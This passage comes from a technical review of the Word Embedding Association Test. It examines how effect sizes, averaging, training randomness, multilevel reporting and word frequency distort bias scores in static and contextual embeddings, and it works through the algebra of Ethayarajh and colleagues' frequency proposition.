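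Their other main theorem concerns the case where d is 0. Suppose X contains one word with a score of 0.10 and one with −0.10, and Y does too. Both lists have a mean of 0, so d is 0, although all four words lean towards either men or women. d is also 0 if every word leans towards men, as long as the two lists have the same mean and the scores are not all identical. If the scores are all identical, d is undefined, even when they are all exactly 0 and the embedding therefore favours neither gender for these words.

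Whether this is a defect depends on what you want d to measure. Schröder and colleagues count a set of words as biased if even one word in it lies closer to one attribute list than to the other, which makes almost any real set biased. WEAT was built to compare two lists chosen in advance, and it returns zero when the lists don't differ on average. Even so, a small d does not show that an embedding is free of bias, and a debiasing method that reduces d to zero may leave much of the bias in place.

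### Averages of averages

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to the averaging in d as well as in the p-value. Means vary less than the numbers being averaged, so in their view the denominator is too small and leads to false confidence.

Longer attribute lists can shrink the denominator and so raise d, even when the associations stay the same. Suppose individual cosines scatter independently with a standard deviation of 0.08, roughly the value observed for neutral words, and that the words within a target list differ in no other way. Within each target list, the scores then have a standard deviation of 0.04 with eight words per attribute list and 0.023 with 25. A true difference of 0.03 between the target lists would give a d of 0.70 with eight attribute words and 1.10 with 25. Each word's score is more precise with longer attribute lists, but values of d from tests with attribute lists of different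 lengths aren't directly comparable.

Their best-known figure is harder to accept. They simulated 10,000 tests with no bias, using eight words in each of the four lists, and report that about 38 per cent had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. If so, most "large" WEAT effects would mean nothing. But when all the scores come from one normal distribution, the probability calculated from the relation between d and the correlation is below 1 per cent. Other results in the paper fit the lower figure. Reshuffling the sample that had a d of 1.27 gave a p-value of 0.0086, and that sample's S of 0.39 had a p-value of 0.01 in the same 10,000 simulations. The axis of their plot of simulated effect sizes runs to 5, although d cannot exceed 2 when the lists are the same length, so the simulation probably divided by something other than the pooled standard deviation.

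Few readers who see an effect size reported as "1.27, large" will expect the underlying differences in distance to be a few hundredths and possibly close to zero. In the sample with a d of 1.27, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between X and Y in average distance to the A words ran from 0.005 to 0.061. For the B words, it ran from −0.03 to 0.009.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose modelling the individual cosine distances instead of computing a single number. Their Bayesian model starts from the rough assumption that distances centre on 1, the value for unrelated words, and updates it with the data. It estimates each target word's average distance to four groups of words: attributes from its own stereotype, attributes from other groups' stereotypes, neutral words, and ordinary words about people. The last two are controls, which WEAT lacks. The model also estimates these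 four averages across all target words, so that data from the other words inform the estimates for a word with few data points.

They applied it to lists for religion, gender and race in Google News, GloVe and Reddit embeddings. The intervals were fairly wide and the differences between the four kinds of attribute mostly small, so they concluded that the usual short lists rarely give strong evidence of systematic bias. This does not show that bias is absent. The model also has no term for individual attribute words, so if "greedy" is close to every target word, each of those distances counts as separate evidence. The intervals may therefore still be too narrow.

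### Training the embedding again

The scores also vary because SGNS and GloVe start from random numbers. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) trained both methods repeatedly on two Reddit forums and a set of Wikipedia articles, changing only the random seed. It studied the gender scores of single words, from which d is calculated, but not d itself.

Most words had an intraclass correlation above 0.6 between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 to 0.75 is considered moderate. Frequent words were more consistent. With SGNS on Wikipedia, 0.01 per cent of 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary. Both shares are tiny, but WEAT lists of names or insects use rarer words.

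Random noise of this kind usually lowers d, because it widens the spread within the lists without moving their means in any consistent direction. For example, noise that made up 40 per cent of the variance within the lists would lower a D of 2 to 1.55, and the corresponding d from 1.41 to 1.22. An unstable embedding is therefore more likely to mask an association than to produce a false one, though in short lists the noise can also shift the means by chance.

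The study also checked whether words in the same list behave alike when the gender pair changes, for example from he/she to father/mother. They did for most of the eight-word lists from the 2017 gender tests, but the mathematics list was consistent on the science forum and much less so on the history forum. A list that measures a single concept in one corpus may not do so in another. Different scoring rules agreed poorly on the size of a word's bias, even though their scores had correlations between 0.84 and 0.92.

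### Reporting the parts separately

Because a single effect size obscures the values behind it, the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) of Wolfe and colleagues reports results at three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary d. Level 2 gives an effect size for each target list. This is the list's average cosine with the A words minus its average with the B words, divided by the standard deviation across all the attribute words. Level 2 extends the single-category test from one word to a whole list, and its permutation test reshuffles the attribute words. Level 3 reports the four average cosines without dividing them, together with their standard deviations.

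Wolfe and colleagues repeated the ten original tests on the GloVe vectors. Five appear below, with an asterisk marking each significant Level 2 result.

| Targets (X / Y), attributes (A / B) | Level 1: d | Level 2: X | Level 2: Y | Mean cosines of X with A, B | Mean cosines of Y with A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.60* | −0.69* | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.13 |
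| Male / female names, career / family | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.23 |
| Mathematics / arts, male / female terms | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.23, 0.24 |
| Science / arts, male / female terms | 1.23 | 0.83* | −0.05 | 0.15, 0.11 | 0.22, 0.22 |
| Young / old people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.02 |

In the last row, both young and old people's names lie closer to the pleasant words, so the d of 1.21 does not mean that old names are associated with unpleasant words. In the careers test, almost the whole effect comes from the association between female names and family words, and male names hardly lean either way. For mathematics and arts, a "large" effect consists of two gaps of 0.01. Of the ten tests, only the flowers and insects test and the musical instruments and weapons test have target lists that lean significantly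 in opposite directions, so none of the tests about social groups does.

The levels also help readers interpret changes over time. In embeddings trained on books from successive decades, d for mathematics and arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. Although the rise looks like the return of a stereotype, neither subject had a significant effect at Level 2 in the 1990s (0.38 for mathematics and −0.18 for arts).

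The 1.25 can still be correct, because the two levels test different things. Level 1 keeps the male and female terms fixed and compares mathematics words with arts words. Level 2 keeps the mathematics words fixed and compares eight male terms with eight female ones, whose cosines vary for many reasons. So Level 1 can give a clear result even when both Level 2 results are unclear. Levels 1 and 2 both divide by a standard deviation, so only Level 3 shows how big a difference is.

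Level 2 has a disadvantage that d lacks. If all names lie slightly closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, that shared difference cancels when d compares young names with old names, but it remains in both Level 2 results. The two positive values for names may therefore reflect associations with young and old people, or only a difference between the two attribute lists. If pleasant words are more frequent than unpleasant ones and frequency affects the cosine, Level 2 includes that effect in full.

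## How a word's frequency gets into its vector

The cosine ignores vector length, so frequency can change a WEAT score only by changing the vectors' directions. Frequency also changes their lengths, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Length does affect bias measures that use an inner product instead of the cosine.

### Length

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, derive a relation between length and frequency from a simple model of how text arises. A topic vector c of length 1 drifts through the space as the text proceeds, and each word w appears with a probability proportional to exp(w · c). Over time the topic points in every direction equally often. A longer word vector has larger positive inner products with some topics and larger negative ones with others. The exponential function gains more from the positive ones than it loses from the negative ones, so the word becomes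 more probable overall. If the word vectors themselves point evenly in all directions, the result is

log p(w) ≈ ‖w‖² / (2m) − log Z

where p(w) is the word's share of the text, m is the number of entries in a vector and Z is a constant. With 300 entries, a word ten times as frequent as another should have a squared norm about 1,380 larger.

To test this, Arora and colleagues trained vectors on 3 billion words of Wikipedia and found a correlation of 0.75 between a vector's squared length and its word's log frequency. The relation was tighter for frequent words. However, their training objective, derived from the same theory, fits the log count of each word pair to the squared length of the pair's summed vectors, so it partly builds in long vectors for frequent words. GloVe gives each word a separate number, b, that can absorb the word's frequency, so the vector's length doesn't have to reflect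 it as much.

The word2vec software produces a different curve. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, trained skip-gram vectors on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Average vector length rose with word frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell.

| Word | Occurrences | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.83 |
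| june | 73 | 5.95 |
| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| holes | 2,465 | 3.41 |
| theory | 27,702 | 1.90 |
| the | 257,866 | 1.49 |

"October" and "June" occur in similar contexts, mostly the dates of schools and conferences, and the more frequent month has the longer vector. "May" is usually a verb in these abstracts and appears in many different contexts. During training, each context pulls the word's vector in a different direction, and the pulls partly cancel, which shortens the vector. "Holes" is about as frequent as "may", but it mostly follows "black", and its vector is longer.

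Frequent words also tend to have more varied contexts in ordinary text, so the two influences on vector length are hard to separate. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated them by editing the corpus. They took a word such as "squad" and replaced about half of its occurrences in Wikipedia with one invented word, a quarter with a second, an eighth with a third, and so on. The invented words had nearly the same contexts but very different frequencies, and the more frequent ones had longer vectors. In a second experiment, they held a word's frequency constant and scattered some of its occurrences at random through the text. Its vector became shorter as the share of random occurrences grew. The downward bend in the physics abstracts therefore probably comes from the varied contexts of frequent words rather than from frequency itself.

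There is no general rule that frequent words have long vectors. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, even cite earlier findings of the opposite, with frequent tokens shorter than rare ones. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model treats as a unit.)

### Direction

Frequency can affect the cosine between two word vectors even after dividing by their norms. Suppose each vector has three entries, the first encoding frequency and the other two encoding meaning. Two common words with unrelated meanings might have the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Their inner product is 1 and each has a norm of √5, so their cosine is 0.2. If the second word were rare, its vector might be (−1, 0, 2), and the cosine would be −0.2. The norms are the same in both cases, so scaling the vectors to equal length doesn't remove the difference.

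Real embeddings contain something like that first entry. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined ready-made word2vec and GloVe vectors, along with several other sets, and found a large common component in every set. The average of all the GloVe vectors had a norm of 3.15, while the individual vectors had an average norm of 8.30. After subtracting the common component, Mu and Viswanath used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. A word's position along the top two directions was visibly related to its frequency. (They propose deleting such directions as a general improvement.) This crowding into a few directions, known as anisotropy, conflicts with the even spread that Arora and colleagues assume, although Mu and Viswanath show that a relaxed version of the theory can accommodate it.

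*FRAGE* (2018) reports that rare and popular words lie in different regions of the embedding space. Difference in meaning does not explain this well, because more than half of the rare words were nouns or variants of popular words and should have been near them.

Wilson and Schakel's invented words are better evidence, since those standing in for the same real word differ in frequency but hardly in meaning. They trained the vectors with CBOW, the word2vec method that predicts a word from its neighbours. Among the stand-ins for "the", the cosine with the most frequent one fell steadily as the words got rarer. Noise in the rare words' vectors could produce that by itself, but the cosine with the rarest one rose steadily as the words got rarer, which suggests that a vector's direction shifts systematically with frequency.

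### Wikipedia in order and shuffled

The most thorough study of how this affects cosines is *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022). They used SGNS, GloVe and FastText to train 300-entry vectors on the English Wikipedia of April 2021, which had 1.2 billion words after cleaning. FastText is a relative of SGNS that builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling. They left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences, so even their "rare" words are not extremely rare.

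They sorted the vocabulary into bins by order of magnitude of frequency. For every combination of two bins, they drew 500 random pairs of words and averaged their cosines. The averages varied with frequency, even though random pairs should mostly be unrelated. All three methods gave the highest averages for pairs of frequent words. With GloVe, much as in the three-entry example, words of similar frequency also had moderate to high cosines, whether they were common or rare, while words of very different frequency, such as a million occurrences and a hundred, had low ones.

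This could still be a fact about English, since common words may really be closer in meaning to one another than rare words are. To check, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in the corpus and retrained the embeddings, an approach also used in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023).

Shuffling a text keeps every word's frequency but removes every real association. In the small text described earlier, "nurse" and "hospital" would occur together twice by chance. After shuffling, they are expected to occur together twice, so the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is 1 and the PMI is 0. The same holds for every other pair, apart from random variation. Under Levy and Goldberg's equation, the inner product of any word vector with any context vector should then be −log k, which a single vector shared by all words would satisfy. Drawing the noise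 words in proportion to frequency to the power 3/4 changes the target for each context word, but that target is still the same for every word being represented. GloVe's vectors don't have to encode frequency either, because in a shuffled text the expected log count of a pair is the sum of one number for each word and a constant, which the b terms can fit exactly.

The average cosine varied between combinations of bins, whereas ideal training would have made it the same for all of them. All three methods gave high cosines between words with about 10,000 occurrences or more, but how the cosines fell for other combinations depended on the method. With SGNS, rare words had low cosines with one another. Four more shuffles gave the same pattern, as did a similarity measure based on the straight-line distance between vectors.

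Valentini and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to SGNS vectors, using 100 words from each frequency bin. They first scaled every vector to unit length, which Mu and Viswanath had not done, so differences in length can't explain the result. The top two components followed frequency in the ordinary Wikipedia, and more clearly in the shuffled one. The rare words were also more scattered. A word that occurs 100 times has at most about 2,000 neighbours in the text, so each rare word picks up its own set of chance associations. A very frequent word has neighbours from across the whole vocabulary, and they differ little from those of any other frequent word.

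The pattern develops during training. After one pass through the shuffled text, rare words had fairly high cosines with one another, and by the last pass frequency had become the main source of variation among the vectors. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the early cosines are high because rare words have barely moved from their starting positions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because random starting vectors with 300 entries have cosines near zero. A small shift in a shared direction would raise the cosines if the starting vectors were short enough, but the experiment doesn't test this.

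None of the 78 combinations of settings that Valentini and colleagues tried on the shuffled corpus avoided the problem. They tested 6 combinations for GloVe and 36 each for SGNS and FastText, varying the context window (2, 5 or 10 words) and whether to add the context vectors to the word vectors. For SGNS and FastText, they also varied the number of noise words (1, 5 or 15) and whether to draw these in proportion to frequency or to its 3/4 power. For each combination, they measured how far the bin averages departed from the overall average. As a control, they reassigned the cosines to word pairs at random, which gave departures close to zero. The real departures were well above the control in all 78 cases, and no setting made them consistently larger or smaller.

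For SGNS and GloVe, this is convincing evidence of an artefact, a pattern that the method produces without any corresponding association in the text. The evidence is weaker for FastText, which also uses spelling, because shuffling the words doesn't change how they are spelled. Frequent words tend to be short, so some of the FastText pattern may reflect spelling. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the pattern in the ordinary Wikipedia is artificial. Meaning doesn't affect which words appear together in shuffled text, but it does in real text, so some of the extra similarity between common words there may be genuine.

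### Contextual models

In BERT, by contrast, cosine appears to understate the similarity of frequent words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. Cosines were lower for more frequent words, whether or not the meanings matched. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged 54 per cent to have the same meaning, but a cutoff on the cosine, tuned to match human judgements overall, classified only 25 per cent that way.

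Occurrences of frequent words still had lower cosines with each other after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses. Frequent words usually have more senses, which could also lower the cosine. The effect appeared again in a second data set, where people had rated the similarity of two different words in context. Frequency alone explained only 6 per cent of the variation in cosine between different words, but more frequent words still had lower cosines after the researchers accounted for the human ratings.

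Zhou and colleagues propose that frequent words have lower cosines with other words because their vectors occupy a larger region of the space. They collected ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere enclosing each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with log frequency. A larger sphere can cover a wider range of angles from the origin, so a smaller share of its points may lie within a given angle of another word. They give a formal argument for this in two dimensions, but acknowledge that it doesn't explain why cosines are also lower between occurrences of the same frequent word. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) had already reported that rare words have less varied vectors and are easier to identify from them.

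Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, attribute the underestimation to vector length instead. They averaged BERT's vectors for each word over its occurrences and found that frequent words had longer average vectors. With a list of function words excluded, the correlation between length and log frequency was 0.38. They argue that a larger norm in the denominator makes the cosine smaller. But length alone can't change a cosine. If the norms grow while the inner product stays constant, the angle must have changed, and an explanation has to account for that change.

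Personal names, which WEAT often uses, show a similar difference in variety. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, placed 3,757 first names in the same 1,000 contexts and ran them through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. Rarer names had more similar vectors across contexts, with a rank correlation between frequency and self-similarity as strong as −0.76. Since every name had identical contexts, differences in the test sentences can't be responsible. The models do split rare names into pieces more often, however, and that may contribute. (Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew a separate finding of the paper, about similarity between layers, because of a coding error.)

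These results don't strictly contradict the ones for static embeddings, because Valentini and colleagues compared random pairs of words, whereas the BERT studies compared single occurrences and took human judgements into account. In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) still list as one of cosine's faults that it underestimates the similarity of frequent words. They propose measuring similarity by how often a classifier confuses two words.

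Language models also contain a fixed table of input vectors, one per token, which resembles a static embedding. Recent results for these tables look more like those from the shuffled Wikipedia. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked the tables through the training of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. The match with human similarity ratings levelled off early, but words of similar frequency rank kept moving closer together throughout training. Only the 100 most common words lost all trace of their random starting positions. Bernas and colleagues found that frequent tokens also move less from one stage of training to the next. The correlation between log frequency and a token's distance from its own average position was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but −0.2 and 0.1 in two sizes of EuroBERT, so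 the effect isn't universal.

Frequency's effect on a vector also depends on which part of the model the vector comes from. According to *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), GPT-2's output vectors, which the model uses to score possible next words, have a clear frequency direction, and removing that direction spreads the vectors more evenly. BERT's internal vectors just before the prediction step have almost no component along the corresponding direction. But *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that contextual vectors in multilingual BERT do cluster by frequency.

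Averaging a word's vectors over several sentences for WEAT cancels some of the variation between occurrences, so it may reduce the underestimation of cosine similarity that Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found for single occurrences. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues say the effect of this underestimation on WEAT and similar bias scores remains unclear.

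## Why unequal frequencies shift the score

If one word is common and another is rare, they can have the same association with a third word in a text but lie at different angles to it in the embedding. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved a version of this in 2019 (Proposition 1), showing that WEAT gives an unbiased word a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. They claim more broadly in the abstract that WEAT "systematically overestimates bias". The proposition doesn't cover the frequency of the target words or the direction of the error, so proving the broader claim takes further steps.

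### The proof

The proof starts by defining an unbiased word. An embedding method such as SGNS tries to reproduce a table M with a row for every word and a column for every context word. In SGNS, the entry for w and a is PMI(w, a) − log k. Ethayarajh and colleagues call w unbiased with respect to the pair (a, b) if

M(w, a) = M(w, b)

Since log k cancels, this means PMI(w, a) = PMI(w, b), or equivalently p(w | a) = p(w | b), so w makes up the same share of a's neighbours as of b's. If "door" is one in 10,000 of the words near "male" and one in 10,000 of the words near "female", then "door" is unbiased, even if "male" occurs ten times as often as "female".

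The next step assumes perfect reconstruction, meaning that the inner product of a word vector and a context vector equals the table entry exactly. An unbiased w then has the same inner product with the context vectors of a and b. WEAT ignores context vectors, so the proof also assumes that every context vector is the corresponding word vector multiplied by one positive number, λ. Dividing by λ gives

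w · a = w · b = c

where c is just a name for the shared value. With one word in each attribute list, the association score becomes

s = cos(w, a) − cos(w, b) = (c / ‖w‖) × (1/‖a‖ − 1/‖b‖)

Finally, the proof assumes that the squared norm of a word's vector is a linear function of the word's log frequency, ‖a‖² = α₁ log p(a) + α₂, with the same two constants for every word. Then a and b have equal norms exactly when they are equally frequent, and if their frequencies differ, the last bracket isn't zero. With c = 1, ‖w‖ = 4, ‖a‖ = 2 and ‖b‖ = 2.5, the cosines are 0.125 and 0.100. The score is 0.025, although w is equally associated with a and b in the text.

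This is consistent with the rule that stretching a vector leaves its cosines unchanged, because in the proof the text fixes w · a. A longer a therefore has to lie closer to a right angle with w.

The proposition has an exception when c = 0, which the paper doesn't discuss. Both cosines are then 0, so the score is 0 no matter how much a and b differ in frequency.

Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the requirement also applies to GloVe, which fits log counts instead of PMI. But if M holds the log counts, an "unbiased" word is one that occurs the same number of times near a as near b. If "male" is ten times as frequent as "female", "door" would then have to make up a ten times larger share of the words near "female", which few people would call unbiased. The definition makes more sense after subtracting the separate number that GloVe learns for each word. If those numbers are close to the words'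 log counts, which the paper cites as a conjecture, GloVe's table matches the SGNS table up to a constant.

The target word's frequency enters the formula only through ‖w‖, which can change the size of a nonzero score but not its sign, and can't make a zero score nonzero. Later papers often omit that the result is restricted to attribute words. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, repeats the statement that the 2019 paper proves systematic overestimation but omits the conditions. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe the finding as a sensitivity to "word frequency and list selection" in degenerate cases, which doesn't specify which words' frequency matters. A reader who knows the result only from such summaries could easily mistake it for a theorem about rare names. None of the experiments in the 2019 paper varies the frequency of attribute words.

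### Where the assumptions fail

Ordinary embeddings cannot reproduce PMI perfectly. When Levy and Goldberg trained SGNS on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with k = 5, the value of the training objective was 39 per cent off its theoretical optimum with 100 entries per vector, 36 per cent off with 500 and 7 per cent off with 1,000. Word pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reproduce.

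This failure may do little harm to the argument. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, sampled word pairs from Wikipedia and found that the errors in the inner products were centred on roughly zero and were smaller for more frequent pairs. Such errors make the scores noisier, especially for rare words, but don't push them all in one direction.

The assumption about context vectors is in worse shape. Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-entry vectors on Wikipedia articles with both methods. GloVe's context vectors were close to noisy copies of its word vectors, as the proof requires. With SGNS, the word vectors crowded into a narrow cone and the context vectors pointed almost the opposite way, so nearly every inner product between the two kinds was negative. Mimno and Thompson trace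 this to the noise words, which outweigh the real pairs early in training and push the two sets of vectors apart. (When the 2019 paper later needs a value for λ, it uses 1 and cites Mimno and Thompson in support, although their SGNS measurements suggest a negative number.)

Better training wouldn't rescue the assumption, because it conflicts with the PMI equation. If context vectors are λ times the word vectors, then λ‖w‖² = PMI(w, w) − log k. The 2018 paper also assumes that every word has the same probability, ρ, of occurring near another copy of itself, which gives

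λ‖w‖² = log ρ − log p(w) − log k

Suppose k = 5, ρ = 0.001 (an invented value), and each word makes up one in 100,000 words of the text. Then λ‖w‖² is log 20, or 3.0. Two unrelated words have a PMI of 0, so λ times their inner product is −log 5, or −1.6, and their cosine is −0.54. Three words unrelated to one another would each have to be more than 120 degrees from the other two, which is impossible. *Analogies Explained* (2019) makes the general objection that word and context vectors can be identical only if the PMI table is positive semi-definite, which the tables of typical corpora are not.

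A different weakness of the norm formula is that its two supporting sources give opposite signs for the relation between word frequency and vector length. In the model of Arora and colleagues, frequent words have longer vectors. In the 2018 formula above, log p(w) has a minus sign, so rare words have longer vectors. Proposition 1 holds either way, since it requires only that unequal frequencies produce unequal norms, but the direction of the error changes. In the numerical example, w leans towards a, the attribute word with the shorter vector. That is the rarer word in the model of Arora and colleagues and the more frequent word under the 2018 formula.

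Trained SGNS vectors don't follow either formula closely, partly because their length also depends on how varied a word's contexts are. If a and b were "may" and "holes", which are about equally frequent in Schakel and Wilson's physics abstracts, 1/‖a‖ and 1/‖b‖ would differ by 0.155, more than the 0.1 in the example. Matching the words' frequencies therefore doesn't guarantee the equal-length attribute vectors that the algebra requires.

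Real attribute lists also contain several words. If w is unbiased with respect to each of several pairs, its score is the average of the pairs' separate errors, and these can cancel. For example, one pair with norms of 2 and 2.5 and another with norms of 2.5 and 2 give a score of zero when c is the same for both, although the norms differ within each pair. So equal frequency within each pair is no longer necessary for a score of zero.

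If w has the same nonzero inner product with a and b, and a and b differ in length, then w's cosine with a differs from its cosine with b. This holds for any vectors. The failed assumptions matter for whether a word that is neutral in the text has equal inner products with a and b, which nobody has proved for SGNS.

### What the target words' frequency adds

An error that is the same for every target word cancels between the two target lists, so a non-zero score for one word doesn't by itself make the WEAT result non-zero. The 2019 paper states only that S and d "can be non-zero" when all the target words are unbiased. The following illustration, which isn't in the paper, uses the proof's assumptions to show when this happens.

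This example again uses c = 1, ‖a‖ = 2 and ‖b‖ = 2.5, so the bracket in the formula is 1/2 − 1/2.5 = 0.1. The two words in X have norms of 4 and 4.2, the two in Y have norms of 2 and 2.1, and all four are unbiased.

| Target word | Norm | Cosine with a | Cosine with b | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.0 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| x₂ | 4.2 | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.024 |
| y₁ | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
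| y₂ | 2.1 | 0.238 | 0.190 | 0.048 |

The mean score is 0.0244 for X and 0.0488 for Y, and the population standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0122, so d = −1.99. This is almost the largest effect possible, although none of the words in the text is biased toward a or b.

Unequal attribute norms create an error in every score, and the target norms rescale it. In this setting the difference between the lists is a product:

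difference = c × (mean of 1/‖x‖ − mean of 1/‖y‖) × (1/‖a‖ − 1/‖b‖)

Here that is 1 × (0.244 − 0.488) × 0.1 = −0.0244. The two target lists score differently only when norms are unequal among both the targets and the attributes. If a and b had equal norms, all four scores would be zero, however different the targets, and if the four targets had equal norms, all four scores would be the same.

Even a tiny attribute imbalance can produce an extreme d, because d doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. With ‖b‖ = 2.01 instead of 2.5, the difference is only −0.0006, but d is still −1.99. In a real embedding, scores also vary for other reasons, and that variation would make a difference of 0.0006 negligible. The distortion matters when it is comparable to the ordinary spread of the scores.

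Despite its faults, the 2018 formula, again with k = 5 and ρ = 0.001, gives a rough idea of the error's size. Suppose a and the X words each make up one in 100,000 words of the text, b and the Y words are ten times rarer, and every target occurs with both attributes eight times as often as chance predicts. The formula then gives a difference of about 0.01 between the lists. The mean differences in the ten GloVe tests of 2017 ranged from 0.025 to 0.158, so an error of that size would be minor for the test of careers and family but not for the test of mathematics and arts.

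Balanced attributes protect the test only if the targets are neutral. Suppose that ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are both 2 and that all four targets lean equally towards a, with w · a exceeding w · b by 0.4. The scores are then 0.050, 0.048, 0.100 and 0.095, and d is again −1.99. The two lists have the same association by the 2019 paper's standard, which compares p(w | a) with p(w | b), but different associations if the angle is the right measure.

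### The same product from a shared direction

The product rule doesn't depend on the disputed norm formula. Word vectors also share directions that follow frequency, even after scaling every vector to length 1. Let f be a word's position along one such direction. The cosine of w and a is then f(w) × f(a) plus a remainder from all the other directions. Averaging over the lists gives

difference between X and Y = (F_X − F_Y) × (F_A − F_B) + difference in the remainders

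where F_X is the average of f over X, and likewise for the other lists. This holds for lists of any length. If X averages 0.3, Y 0.1, A 0.2 and B 0.05, the first term is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. For comparison, the names from the hiring study differed by 0.045 in the GloVe vectors. (These values of f are invented. With several frequency directions, the distortion is the sum of one product for each.)

The formula uses only the gaps between words' f values, so adding the same amount to every f doesn't change the result. The rule can therefore fit both patterns Valentini and colleagues found, with rare words close to one another in GloVe and far apart in SGNS.

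van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, describe the same mechanism in words. Embeddings tend to group frequent words together and rare words together, and people use positive words more often than negative ones. A group whose names are rare in a corpus can thus appear close to unpleasant words, whatever the corpus says about the people. Their formula scores the pleasant and unpleasant words against the names, the reverse of the usual arrangement, but swapping the roles leaves the product unchanged. It would alter only the standard deviation in d, and they don't divide by one.

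Here too, frequency shifts the score only if the target lists differ in average position along the frequency direction and the attribute lists do as well. If the pleasant and unpleasant words had the same average position, rare names would not score as more unpleasant because they are rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues think that gender tests usually avoid this problem because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent, but that tests using lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not. By the product rule, when the attributes are matched gender terms, it doesn't matter whether mathematics words are more common than arts words, provided both lists are neutral. That protection is weaker for "he" and "she", since "he" is more frequent in many English texts.

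### Which way the score moves

When frequency shifts target and attribute vectors along a shared direction, words of similar frequency move closer together. This raises d when X is the more frequent target list and A is the more frequent attribute list, or when both are the rarer ones. It lowers d when X is more frequent than Y but A is rarer than B.

The norm version gives the same result if c is positive. Whether frequent words have long or short vectors doesn't matter, because switching between them changes the sign of both brackets and leaves their product unchanged. If c is negative, the distortion reverses and common words move towards rare ones.

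Under the proof's assumptions, λc equals PMI minus log k, so the sign of c depends on k, the number of noise words used in training. Suppose "nurse" is a target word with a PMI of 2.08 for both attribute words, the value it had with "hospital" in the small text described earlier. With 5 noise words, log k is 1.61 and λc is 0.47. With 15, log k is 2.71 and λc is −0.63, so the error in the score for "nurse" changes sign even though the text is the same. With 8, c is 0 and there is no error.

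Most pairs of words occur together far less than five times as often as chance predicts, so the theory predicts a negative c for most pairs when k = 5. In trained embeddings, however, the typical inner product between word vectors is slightly positive, as one would expect from vectors crowded into a cone. Ono and colleagues sampled 2,000 vectors from each of several models and found average cosines of 0.059 for word2vec and 0.192 for GloVe. For static embeddings, "like moves towards like" is therefore the better guess, though the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

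The shift can make a real association look larger or smaller, depending on the association's direction. The table below uses a fixed distortion of −0.024, about the size in the four-word example. The scores within each list have a standard deviation of 0.03 for reasons unrelated to the distortion.

| True difference between X and Y | d without distortion | Measured difference | d with distortion | Result |
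|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.040 | −1.11 | −0.064 | −1.46 | inflated |
| 0 | 0 | −0.024 | −0.74 | false effect |
| 0.010 | 0.33 | −0.014 | −0.45 | reversed |
| 0.040 | 1.11 | 0.016 | 0.52 | shrunk |

A distortion increases the measured difference if it points the same way as the true difference, and otherwise shrinks it, or reverses it if the distortion is larger than the true difference. If an opposing distortion is more than twice the size of the true difference, the reversed effect is also larger than the true one, as in the third row. A researcher who looked only at the size of d would call that result an overestimate and miss that it has the wrong sign.

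Frequency can also reduce d when the target lists X and Y contain the same mixture of common and rare words but A and B differ in frequency. The errors then cancel in the difference between the target lists' means, but they still spread out the scores within each list. If they add an independent spread of 0.02 to the existing within-list spread of 0.03, a true difference of 0.04 between the means gives a d of 0.97 instead of 1.11.

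### Does WEAT systematically overestimate bias?

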